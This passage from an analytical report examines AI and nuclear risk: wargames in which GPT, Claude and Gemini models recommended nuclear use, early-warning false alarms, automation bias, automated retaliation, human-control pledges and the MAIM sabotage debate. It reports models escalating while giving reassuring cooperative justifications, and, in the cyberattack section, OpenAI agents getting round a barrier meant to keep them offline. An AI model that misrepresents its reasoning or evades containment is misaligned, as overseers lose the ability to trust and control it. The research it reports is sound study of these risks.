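Only one group of students played each country, so the comparison cannot show how often two groups would have disagreed. It does suggest that people also escalate as a crisis develops. The models justified their choices mostly in terms of cooperation and stability, even as those choices became more severe, so a reassuring explanation is poor evidence that a recommendation is cautious.

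Real leaders have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but Payne warns against drawing strong conclusions from that, because there have been only a few severe crises and the leaders involved might not have shown the same restraint under greater pressure.

### Conclusions that hold in every design

In all of these experiments, a model's choices depended strongly on the situation, whether the researchers changed the scenario, the deadline, the country or the language. A model that passes one test may therefore fail another that has the same weapons but a different story. Different models also make different choices in the same situation, so results for one model don't show how the others would behave.

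Models did not show complete restraint about nuclear use in any of the three nuclear experiments from 2026. Versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini each used or recommended nuclear weapons in at least one experiment. Models threatened more often than they struck when they could do either, and the models in Payne's experiment very rarely chose to destroy cities.

The 95% figure describes a set of games with particular rules, so it is wrong to cite it as the chance that a model would recommend a strike. Several models often recommended no escalation when Jensen and colleagues offered that option, which contradicts another well-known claim, that models always refuse to back down. The experiments did not test the frontier models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, which may behave differently.

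### From playing a leader to advising one

Payne is more concerned about models that advise human strategists and shape their discussions than about models that control nuclear weapons. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios. His games are indirect evidence about advisers, because a model playing a leader has to protect its own reputation and carry out its own threats, whereas an adviser makes recommendations that people can reject.

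Casting a model as an adviser doesn't ensure that it will be cautious, however. As an adviser, GPT-5.2 almost never recommended nuclear use under some conditions and almost always did under others. None of these experiments changed only the role, so they cannot show how much it matters. A staff officer who told a model to find a way to win before a deadline would recreate some of the conditions that produced the most nuclear use.

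A model's refusal to answer is not a dependable safeguard. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, declined to say directly whether to launch, so Touchent presented the decision as a game. But refusals were rare when Jensen and colleagues asked for recommendations in realistic scenarios.

Inconsistency is a more practical problem when a model advises people than when it plays a side in a simulation. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five and conventional force the other four. An officer who asks once has a 20% chance of seeing only the nuclear recommendation, with no sign that the model usually recommends conventional force. Asking several times would reveal the disagreement, but staff who are short of time may not do so.

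The officer's reaction matters as well. Advice to strike could alarm experienced staff and make them trust the model less, or it could make a nuclear threat seem like an ordinary option. Researchers could test this directly by giving teams of officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice and comparing their decisions. Jensen and colleagues list studies of how people and models decide together as future work.

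## AI in nuclear warning and command

A model's advice can matter in a real nuclear crisis only if it reaches someone between the sensors that detect missiles and the leader who decides how to respond. The known uses of AI in nuclear warning are near the sensors, and several governments have promised to keep AI away from the launch decision. The rules are vaguest for the stage in between, where officers and officials work out what a signal means.

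### From sensor to launch order

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. The real times for the American response are secret, so the table gives approximate ones drawn from public accounts, such as those of Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer.

| Minutes after launch | Step | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines | Partly automated detection in use |
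| 1–4 | Warning officers judge whether the signal is real | Software to discard false tracks in development |
| 4–10 | Commanders confer and brief the president | Software to combine sensor and intelligence data planned |
| 10–15 | Ground radars confirm or contradict the satellites | Partly automated tracking in use |
| 10–20 | The president decides | Ruled out for the decision, but not clearly for advice |
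| 20–25 | Crews receive the order and launch | Ruled out by US policy |

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the total time for verifying an attack and weighing a response at 15 to 30 minutes. The president gets only part of that time, and Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, before some of these steps had happened. The time pressure comes mainly from land-based missiles, which an attack could destroy in their silos. A president willing to rely on submarines to retaliate could wait to see whether any warheads landed.

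*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the AI that the US military is adding to its warning systems. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Researchers have also proposed using AI to compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, and to recognise a failing sensor from its readings.

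Other countries disclose less. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military published. None concerned nuclear decisions, but the most secret projects might not appear in public requests.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. A training scenario had got into the live warning computers. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not on board. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, learned that the stations had detected nothing, and dismissed the alarm after about six minutes.

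On 3 June 1980, displays at American command posts again showed incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. But the number of missiles displayed kept changing and differed between posts, and the sensors had detected nothing. Engineers traced the fault to a cheap computer chip, which had put 2s into messages that should have reported zero missiles.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The system had misclassified sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket engines. Soviet radars could not yet have detected a missile, so the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide without them. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system.

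In both American cases, the computers that passed on the sensors' correct data introduced the error. Officers could discover this because they had a separate way to check the sensors. Petrov had no such check and relied on his knowledge of how a war would probably start.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the chance of an attack in a given hour is 1 in 10 million. The warning system catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm once in 100,000 hours, or about every 11 years. In 10 million hours we should expect one attack and 100 false alarms, so an alarm means a real attack only about 1% of the time:

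P(attack given alarm) = (0.99 × 10^-7) / (0.99 × 10^-7 + 10^-5) ≈ 1%

The table changes one thing at a time. The two rows with a second sensor assume that it also catches 99% of attacks.

| Situation | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| The system above | 1% |
| It catches every attack | 1% |
| It gives 100 times fewer false alarms | 50% |
| A second sensor must agree, and wrongly does so for 1 false alarm in 1,000 | 91% |
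| A second sensor must agree, and wrongly does so for 1 false alarm in 10 | 9% |
| The original system, in a crisis when the chance of attack is 1 in 10,000 per hour | 91% |

Because attacks are so rare, making sensors more sensitive does almost nothing to make a warning more reliable. Cutting false alarms helps much more, but even after a hundredfold cut, a warning would be about as likely to be false as real.

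Reducing false alarms could also make the remaining ones more dangerous. If leaders acted on one false alarm in 1,000 under the old system, a mistaken launch would happen about once in 11,000 years. If the new system produced 100 times fewer false alarms, but leaders trusted it more and acted on one in ten, the rate would be the same. Fewer false alarms therefore reduce the risk of a mistaken launch only if the chance that leaders act on each one rises by a smaller factor.

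A second sensor is useful because it rarely fails at the same moment as the first. Software that merges data from both could weaken this protection, since one software fault might make the sensors appear to agree. The faults of 1979 and 1980 were of this kind. AI that combines sensor data would be safer if officers could still see each sensor's own readings.

Testers could not confirm a very low false-alarm rate just by watching the system work. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one per 10 million hours, they would need about 30 million hours, or 3,400 years, without a false alarm. They can simulate attacks, but only the kinds they can think of. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to safe use of AI in nuclear decisions. In a crisis, forces disperse, communications increase and the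 rival may try to deceive the sensors. A system trained on peacetime data may therefore perform worst in a crisis, when people are also most likely to believe its alarms.

### Over-trust in machine advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. It may explain an incident that CNN reported in September 2026. According to the retelling in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model in spring 2026 to produce an intelligence report. The report falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) adds that military aircraft were in the air before anyone discovered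 the error.

Keating considers this a textbook case of automation bias, though CNN did not establish how the analyst used the model or how the error was discovered. A careless analyst could have made a similar mistake without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former air force intelligence officer who directs crisis simulations at Stanford, told Keating that bad officers have always failed to question their data. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

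One of CNN's sources believed the incident "almost started a war". That is hard to judge because nobody knows how China would have reacted to a boarding. Even a fight over one ship would have been several steps from nuclear use. But a promise to keep people in charge would not have prevented the incident, since people wrote the report, believed it and sent the aircraft.

Training might reduce the problem. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task. People with no experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

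Slovic and Lin (2026) focus more broadly on the people who receive the advice, warning that current AI could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying people's mental blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. Their article, *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October and builds on decades of research into judgement. In an earlier essay, Slovic and Lin (2020) argued that fast, intuitive reactions dominate human thinking and may be the worst way to decide about nuclear weapons.

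*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) supports the claim about blind spots with survey experiments on nearly 3,000 Americans. One such blind spot is *psychic numbing*, in which people feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. Such biases raised support for nuclear strikes, especially among people with strongly punitive attitudes. Even opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the projected deaths of American troops rose.

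These experiments tested people's biases without AI, so the claim that AI amplifies them is an inference. A system could plausibly do so by giving a leader a simple estimate of how many troops a strike would save. A system could also be designed to reduce these biases, for example by describing what the strike would do to the people it hit.

### Shorter decisions and chain reactions

AI Frontiers argues that hypersonic gliders, which use AI-enabled navigation to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could leave leaders less than ten minutes to make a decision. That figure probably applies to detection by radar. Satellites can detect the heat of the rocket that launches the glider as early as they detect any other launch. Leaders would mainly lose the time they now use to confirm the warning and learn where the weapon is going.

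AI could also give leaders more time. If software did three minutes of analysis in ten seconds, a president could have nearly three more minutes to think. But militaries may use the time saved to act sooner, particularly if they expect their rivals to do so. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants AI to provide a "decision advantage" in a crisis or war. It warns that commanders under pressure may receive machine-generated lists of options that leave out more creative solutions. In a small example of this, models in the simulated crises often proposed conditional cooperation when they could reject the options on offer.

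Automated systems can also trigger one another, and the best-measured case comes from the financial markets. On 6 May 2010, an investment fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. According to the two US market regulators that investigated that day's crash, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts, although together they bought only about 200 more than they sold.

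The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover. The whole market had briefly lost about a trillion dollars in value. Some researchers dispute how much the fund's sale mattered, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating prices that day. Either way, programs each following their own rules produced a collapse that none of their owners wanted.

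One exchange could pause all the traders at once, and officials later cancelled the most absurd trades. Hostile armies have neither protection. The Arms Control Association suggests that nuclear-armed states discuss automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. But each state would have to trust the others to install them.

The comparison fits conventional weapons better than nuclear ones. Nuclear launch systems do not exchange thousands of signals a second with a rival's computers, and people decide whether a warning leads to a launch. Drones, air defences and cyber tools might react to one another at that speed, and could turn a skirmish into a crisis before leaders understood what had happened. AI Frontiers points out that states hide their military AI, so rival systems will probably first meet in a real confrontation.

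### Automated retaliation

The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation with its Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, which went into service in the 1980s. Once someone activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it gave launch authority to a relatively junior officer in a protected bunker. Some form of the system may still be active.

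Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. This could make a crisis safer, because a leader who is sure of retaliation has less need to fire on an uncertain warning. Two American defence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed a US version in 2019. *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) points out that their system would have gone further than Perimeter, because it would have assessed an incoming attack and chosen the response itself.

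A government could also use automation to make threats. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) starts from a familiar weakness of nuclear threats. Carrying one out against a nuclear-armed state would be suicidal, so the target may not believe it. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because the other driver knows that only one of them can still swerve. Handing the launch decision to a computer might make a nuclear threat more believable in the same way.

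They tested the idea on British citizens and Members of Parliament (MPs). In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and President Putin threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacks Russian forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, Russia has announced that AI will launch the weapon automatically if its sensors detect a NATO attack, and Western intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on. The table shows the effect of automation.

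| | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | Up 12 percentage points | Up | No significant change, about 39% in both versions |
| Support for attacking anyway | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | Up 13 points | Up | No significant change |

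In the first experiment, the share of participants strongly opposed to defying Putin rose from 10.9% to 20%. The second experiment left out a sentence stressing that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The effect on willingness to back down was then too small to distinguish from chance.

The MPs' answers only partly fit the theory, because they became more willing to back down but did not think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less certain of their estimates, or thought voters would be more likely to forgive them for giving in to a machine. Unlike the public, each MP also saw both versions, so they may have guessed what the researchers were comparing. All three groups learned for certain that the system was switched on, which a real government would struggle to prove. The experiments are good evidence that a leader might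 be tempted to automate a threat, but weaker evidence that the threat would work.

The public had reason to fear accidents. At the false-alarm rate from the earlier example, a system left on through a 30-day crisis would have a 0.7% chance of launching by mistake, with no human like Petrov to stop it. False alarms would probably be more frequent in wartime, with real aircraft and missiles nearby. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) stress that Perimeter was a defensive system, while a state could use an automated threat of this kind to protect a conquest.

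### The case that leaders will keep control

AI Frontiers argues that no leader would let a machine make the most important decision of their life, or follow its advice against their own judgement. Authoritarian rulers would be the least willing, and in China the authority to launch rests solely with the chairman of the Central Military Commission. A democratic leader who proposed handing over the decision would face a public outcry. Rivals could also try to fool the system with false data, and there is no data from a nuclear war to train it on.

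Militaries also have little need for AI in nuclear command. They want AI to find and strike moving targets quickly, as in the 2026 war with Iran, but nuclear plans mostly cover large targets chosen in advance. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, nuclear-armed powers agree, at least for now, that the danger of an accidental nuclear exchange outweighs any benefit of automating retaliation.

This argument is persuasive for a leader who has time and a working chain of command. Perimeter is the main evidence against it, because Soviet leaders accepted some loss of control when they feared that an attack would kill them first, though they still left the final step to a person. Leaders' views may also change as AI improves. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the risks countries will take with AI in the nuclear field depend partly on their beliefs about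 technical progress, which may not match actual progress.

The argument is less reassuring about AI that advises leaders, because software may shape the briefing from which a leader forms a view. The leader may then never face a choice between the machine's view and their own. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also expects AI's main effect to be on how people think about escalation and risk. That effect could be good. An AI tool could have ended the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 sooner if it had recognised the faulty chip in the first and the reflection from a cloud in the second. Agahi thinks the outcome will depend on how reliable the systems are and whether safeguards keep them in a supporting role.

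### Promises of human control

Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised some form of human control.

| State | Promise |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France | In 2022, to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| United States and China | In 2024, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
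| Russia | None |
| India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan | Not among the states that Schwartz and Horowitz list as having made a commitment |

The 2022 promise covers actions that *inform* a decision, including warning and analysis. The statement by Presidents Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself, so it would allow AI to produce everything the leader reads beforehand. In US law, section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop.

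Chatham House suggests extending the 2024 promise to all nuclear-armed states, or asking their leaders for separate statements if they cannot agree on a joint one. Russia would be the hardest to persuade. Until January 2025, it refused to discuss reducing nuclear risks, including those from AI, unless the talks also covered Ukraine, according to the Asia Research Institute's *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t*.

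Other states have almost no way to check these promises. The Arms Control Association notes that governments have no agreed definition of a "human in the loop" and no means of holding one another to account. An inspector inside a command post could not easily distinguish an officer who weighs a warning from one who approves whatever the screen shows, and a software update could remove the officer's role after the inspector left. No state is likely to let a rival examine its launch software.

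Such a system can stay hidden for years. Blair first described Perimeter publicly in 1993, about eight years after it entered service. A state that automated its forces to threaten others would have to announce it, because a threat works only if others know about it, but a state that only wanted to guarantee retaliation could keep its system secret. Published budgets, contracts and military doctrine offer some clues, and legislators in democracies can question officials under oath. For now, the promises rest mainly on leaders' own wish to keep the launch decision for themselves. According to AI Frontiers, this is also why Biden and Xi found theirs so easy to make.

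## How a race for advanced AI could lead to an attack

Leaders with full control of their nuclear weapons could still choose to start a war over AI. If they expect a rival's AI project to leave their country much weaker, they may launch a preventive attack. This could happen without a false alarm or malfunction, even if leaders on both sides are thinking clearly.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a deal that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach such a deal. One of his answers is the *commitment problem*. A state that is growing stronger may promise not to exploit its strength later, but no court or police force can hold it to that promise.

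Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 to each of them. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war today, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. A is about to finish an AI project that will cut B's chance of winning to 10%. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If B waits, A could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war and will not accept less in a settlement, which leaves B at most 0.2, so B attacks now. Both would have done better if A had given B 0.45 permanently, but B knows that A could take most of it back once the project was finished.

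In general, B attacks if the fall in its chance of winning is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war:

p(now) − p(later) > cost to A + cost to B

In the example, the fall is 0.4 and the combined costs are 0.2. This version of the rule follows *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006), where the declining state makes the offers and can keep everything saved by avoiding war. In Fearon's original model, the rising state makes the offers, so only the declining state's own costs deter it from attacking, and a smaller fall is enough to cause war.

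Uncertainty weakens the case for attacking. If A's project has only a 30% chance of producing the shift, the expected fall is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and B does better to wait. With these numbers, B gains by attacking only if the chance is above 50%. Estimates of the real chance fall on both sides of that threshold. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, puts the chance that a country which alone built superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over all others at more than 50%. A reader who had also investigated the question replied that the chance was below 10%, because reliably defeating a nuclear-armed state is so hard. Both estimates assume that the project succeeds in building superintelligence, so the chance at the project's start would be lower.

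The speed at which B's chance of winning falls also matters. Suppose it falls evenly over ten years instead of all at once, and leaders value each year 5% less than the one before. While A is still fairly weak, it can give B everything in dispute, and B can trust the offer because A delivers it immediately. B can then get up to 0.52 from peace, compared with 0.4 from war. If the whole fall comes next year, A can make such concessions for only one year, and B can get at most 0.24 from peace, which is less than it would get from war.

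Fearon's main historical example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared Russia's growing power. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and forced Germany's ally Austria to give way, so they had reason to worry even if they did not expect an invasion. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

### What nuclear weapons change

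The example leaves out nuclear retaliation. Suppose retaliation would do B five times as much harm as losing whatever is in dispute. A 10% risk of retaliation then adds 0.5 to B's expected loss from attacking, or half the value of what is in dispute.

| Situation | Expected fall | Combined costs | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's project is certain to succeed | 0.40 | 0.20 | Yes |
| It has a 30% chance | 0.12 | 0.20 | No |
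| It is certain to succeed, with a 2% risk of nuclear retaliation | 0.40 | 0.30 | Yes |
| It is certain to succeed, with a 10% risk of nuclear retaliation | 0.40 | 0.70 | No |

Even when the shift is certain, a risk of retaliation above 4% deters the attack. But that threshold depends on how leaders compare being dominated by a rival with a nuclear war. If they thought the two were about equally bad, the loss from retaliation would be 1 instead of 5, and they would accept a risk of up to 20%.

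A small attack may carry almost no nuclear risk. If a hidden cyberattack cut the project's chance of success from 30% to 20%, B would gain 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so B would benefit from attacking if its expected losses from the attack were smaller than that. The rule therefore suggests that sabotage is much more likely than war, although sabotage could lead to war if the victim retaliated.

B's nuclear weapons also limit how much it could lose by falling behind. Fearon returned to the subject in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the American research organisation RAND and Perry World House. He points out that North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion. By the same logic, AI could make A far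 richer and better armed without letting it conquer B. A might still gain an advantage in lesser disputes, where B would not risk nuclear war.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think that whether nuclear deterrence survives matters more than who wins the AI race. In their view, the winner will not rule the world as long as deterrence survives, and losing it would make the world far more dangerous whoever wins.

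### Could AI disarm a nuclear-armed state?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, warns of AI-enabled "superweapons". Some of these could undermine a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as its second-strike capability, by revealing submarines, locating mobile missile launchers or shooting down the missiles that survived. A cyberattack on the systems that carry launch orders could also undermine it.

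Radio waves and light do not travel far through seawater, so navies find submarines mainly by listening for them. AI might pick out a faint engine noise that people would miss, but it cannot recover a sound that never reached the microphone. Goldstein and Salib note that physics limits how much usable information gets through churning water.

The attacker also has to find every submarine at about the same time. If B has ten at sea and A has a 95% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten is only 60%, and a single survivor may carry dozens of warheads. For a 99% chance of destroying all ten, A would need a 99.9% chance against each. These figures assume that each hunt is independent. A new sensor might find all the submarines or none, which would improve the odds of complete success, but A could not rehearse the attack to check. Fearon also reports a colleague's suggestion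 that if the oceans became transparent, states could move their submarines into large lakes such as Superior and Baikal.

A mobile missile launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres after half an hour, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. An attacker therefore has to watch it almost continuously, and AI cannot fill gaps in satellite coverage. AI would help most with analysing the images from a large number of satellites and drones. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer, and that defenders can make the problem harder by adding decoys.

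**Cyberattack.** Nuclear weapons are not on a network that an outsider can easily enter. Military staff can also keep the most important computers physically separate from other networks and check orders against printed codes, and AI could help B find its own weaknesses before A does. An attack that cut B's communications would probably do so only temporarily, so A would still have to destroy the weapons before B restored contact. Still, this is the least reassuring of the technical doubts, because separation can fail. The Stuxnet program damaged Iranian centrifuges controlled by computers that had no internet connection, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents got round a barrier meant to keep them offline.

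**Missile defence.** If a defence has one chance to intercept each of 100 warheads and succeeds 90% of the time, ten get through on average. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 100, it must stop each one with 99.9% reliability. B can respond with decoys and with gliders that change course unpredictably. It can also avoid the defence, for example by smuggling in a weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because of concern about American missile defence.

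The doubts are weaker when A combines several methods. Suppose A destroys 95% of B's 100 single-warhead missiles on the ground, and A's defences stop 90% of the rest. On average, half a warhead gets through, and there is a 61% chance that none does. Neither method would be good enough on its own. Even so, A would be accepting a 39% chance of losing at least one city, based on estimates it had never been able to test.

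Fearon concludes that AI is unlikely to give any state high confidence in a disarming strike against well-prepared nuclear forces. The argument is strongest for countries such as the United States and Russia, which have several kinds of weapon and time to adapt. It is less convincing for a state with a small arsenal, or if AI improves faster than navies can change how they operate.

The adaptations could themselves be dangerous. Goldstein and Salib think a frightened state might let more people order a launch, or automate its retaliation. Fearon thinks a planned first strike would remain unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. AI could therefore increase the risk of nuclear war even if it never makes a disarming strike reliable.

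### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will not wait to find out whether a rival's superweapons work. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that seeks AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, because it might succeed and dominate them or might lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already exists between the leading AI powers, and they recommend ways to make it more stable.

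The activity they most want to deter is "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which thousands of copies of a model design their successors. If this made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. A rival could respond with increasingly severe steps:

1. Spying on the developer's staff, messages and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
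3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Physical strikes on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also think a developer would struggle to protect itself. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in.

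*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes conditions for stability that partly follow Cold War practice. Each side should know which actions would provoke which responses. States should put large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and should keep advanced chips away from reckless governments and terrorists. They should also agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Finally, they should let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service, eventually through agreed inspections.

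The name invites a comparison with mutual assured destruction, but the two differ in important ways.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Satellites detect a missile launch within a minute or so | Data centres are visible, but the work inside them mostly isn't |
| Red line | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance, such as fully autonomous AI research |
| Damage threatened | Millions of deaths and the loss of most major cities | The loss of an AI project |
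| Speed of rebuilding | Decades, if ever | Hours to restore weights from a backup, perhaps one to five years to replace destroyed data centres |
| Timing | After the rival attacks | Before the rival finishes its project |

The last two rows show why MAIM is harder to sustain than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear threat can work without anyone carrying it out. A state that relies on sabotage may have to repeat it each time its rival rebuilds, and each attack could spread the conflict.

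### Objections to MAIM, and the replies

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states cannot see each other's progress well enough. They can observe chips and data centres but not better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials with a strong model that had needed far less computing power than American ones. Development is also spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough might take effect before spies could report it. A government could therefore miss a real threat or attack a harmless project. Spying could also make things worse, because a spy sent to monitor a project may steal its secrets.

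Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has begun autonomous research this year, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm 80% of the time if it has and 20% of the time if it hasn't. An alarm is correct only about 17% of the time. By the earlier rule, the expected fall is about 0.07, far too small to justify a war. But sabotage that carries little risk for the attacker might still look worthwhile, and about five times in six it would hit a project that had not begun autonomous research.

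Hendrycks and Khoja replied to this and other criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that any race to superintelligence has this problem and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspections. They are right that governments would spy on each other anyway. But they don't show that inspections would begin before the first serious false alarm, or that treating sabotage as legitimate wouldn't lead to more of it.

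They also compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison supports the critics on one point, because the 2025 bombing also ended inspections there. Unlike the United States and China, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Critics also argue that MAIM lacks clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that autonomous AI research is a clear red line, and that deterrence can work without precise ones. No state has shut down the US power grid with a cyberattack, although nobody has specified how much damage would provoke a nuclear response. But the move from assisted to autonomous research may be gradual and hidden, which would make it much harder to notice than a blackout. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities for the automated "research intern", and an outsider would find it hard to tell when those people had stopped making the important decisions.

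A related dispute is about timing. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks autonomous research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. Neither side can settle this, because nobody has observed the process.

A more basic objection is that the threatened punishment is too small. A state that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival destroyed it, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Suppose a project costs $500 billion and would be worth $10 trillion to the winner. If sabotage destroys the project but does no other harm, racing is profitable on average when the project has more than a 5% chance of surviving. A larger prize lowers that threshold. Mutual assured destruction avoids this weakness because an attacker would lose far more than it could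 hope to win.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can help even if it does not stop the race. The threat of sabotage may push a developer towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection, which slows it down. A state that carries on also reveals its intentions, and rivals can then consider stronger measures. This is a reasonable case for sabotage as a way to gain time. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because only the top steps of the ladder would deter a determined state, and those carry the risk of nuclear war.

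Three RAND researchers, including Michael Mazarr and Karl Mueller, made several of these criticisms soon after the proposal appeared. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeated them in early 2026, after the reply. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja had pointed out that frontier projects depend on a few huge data centres, fragile supply chains and poor computer security. They are probably right that a rival could disrupt one project, but Mazarr's objection is stronger if the aim is to stop a whole country from continuing to develop AI.

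Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not require the victim to know who attacked it. That is true if the sabotage is only meant to delay the project. But they also want early sabotage to warn a developer that it has crossed a line, and their reply does not reconcile these two positions. Covert sabotage can't act as a warning if the developer thinks its training run failed by accident, and Hendrycks and colleagues consider that kind of confusion an advantage. If the developer suspects an attack but blames the wrong country, sabotage could start a conflict with an uninvolved state.

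RAND researchers have proposed strategies that rely on making an attack less useful. Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" combines a promise not to attack the other side's AI projects with better intelligence, continued investment, and efforts to disperse and protect data centres. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also propose deterring attacks by making the AI industry better able to survive them.

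Mazarr's view is close to the opposite of MAIM, in which fortified data centres are a sign of danger. He compares protected data centres to Cold War submarines, which make a first strike pointless, while Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to missile defences, which make a state harder to restrain. Which comparison fits better depends on what a protected project would produce. If AI progress brings a series of modest advantages, protection is stabilising because nobody has much reason to attack. If it could bring sudden dominance, protecting the project makes rivals more afraid and gives them a reason to strike before the protection is complete.

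### What governments seem to believe

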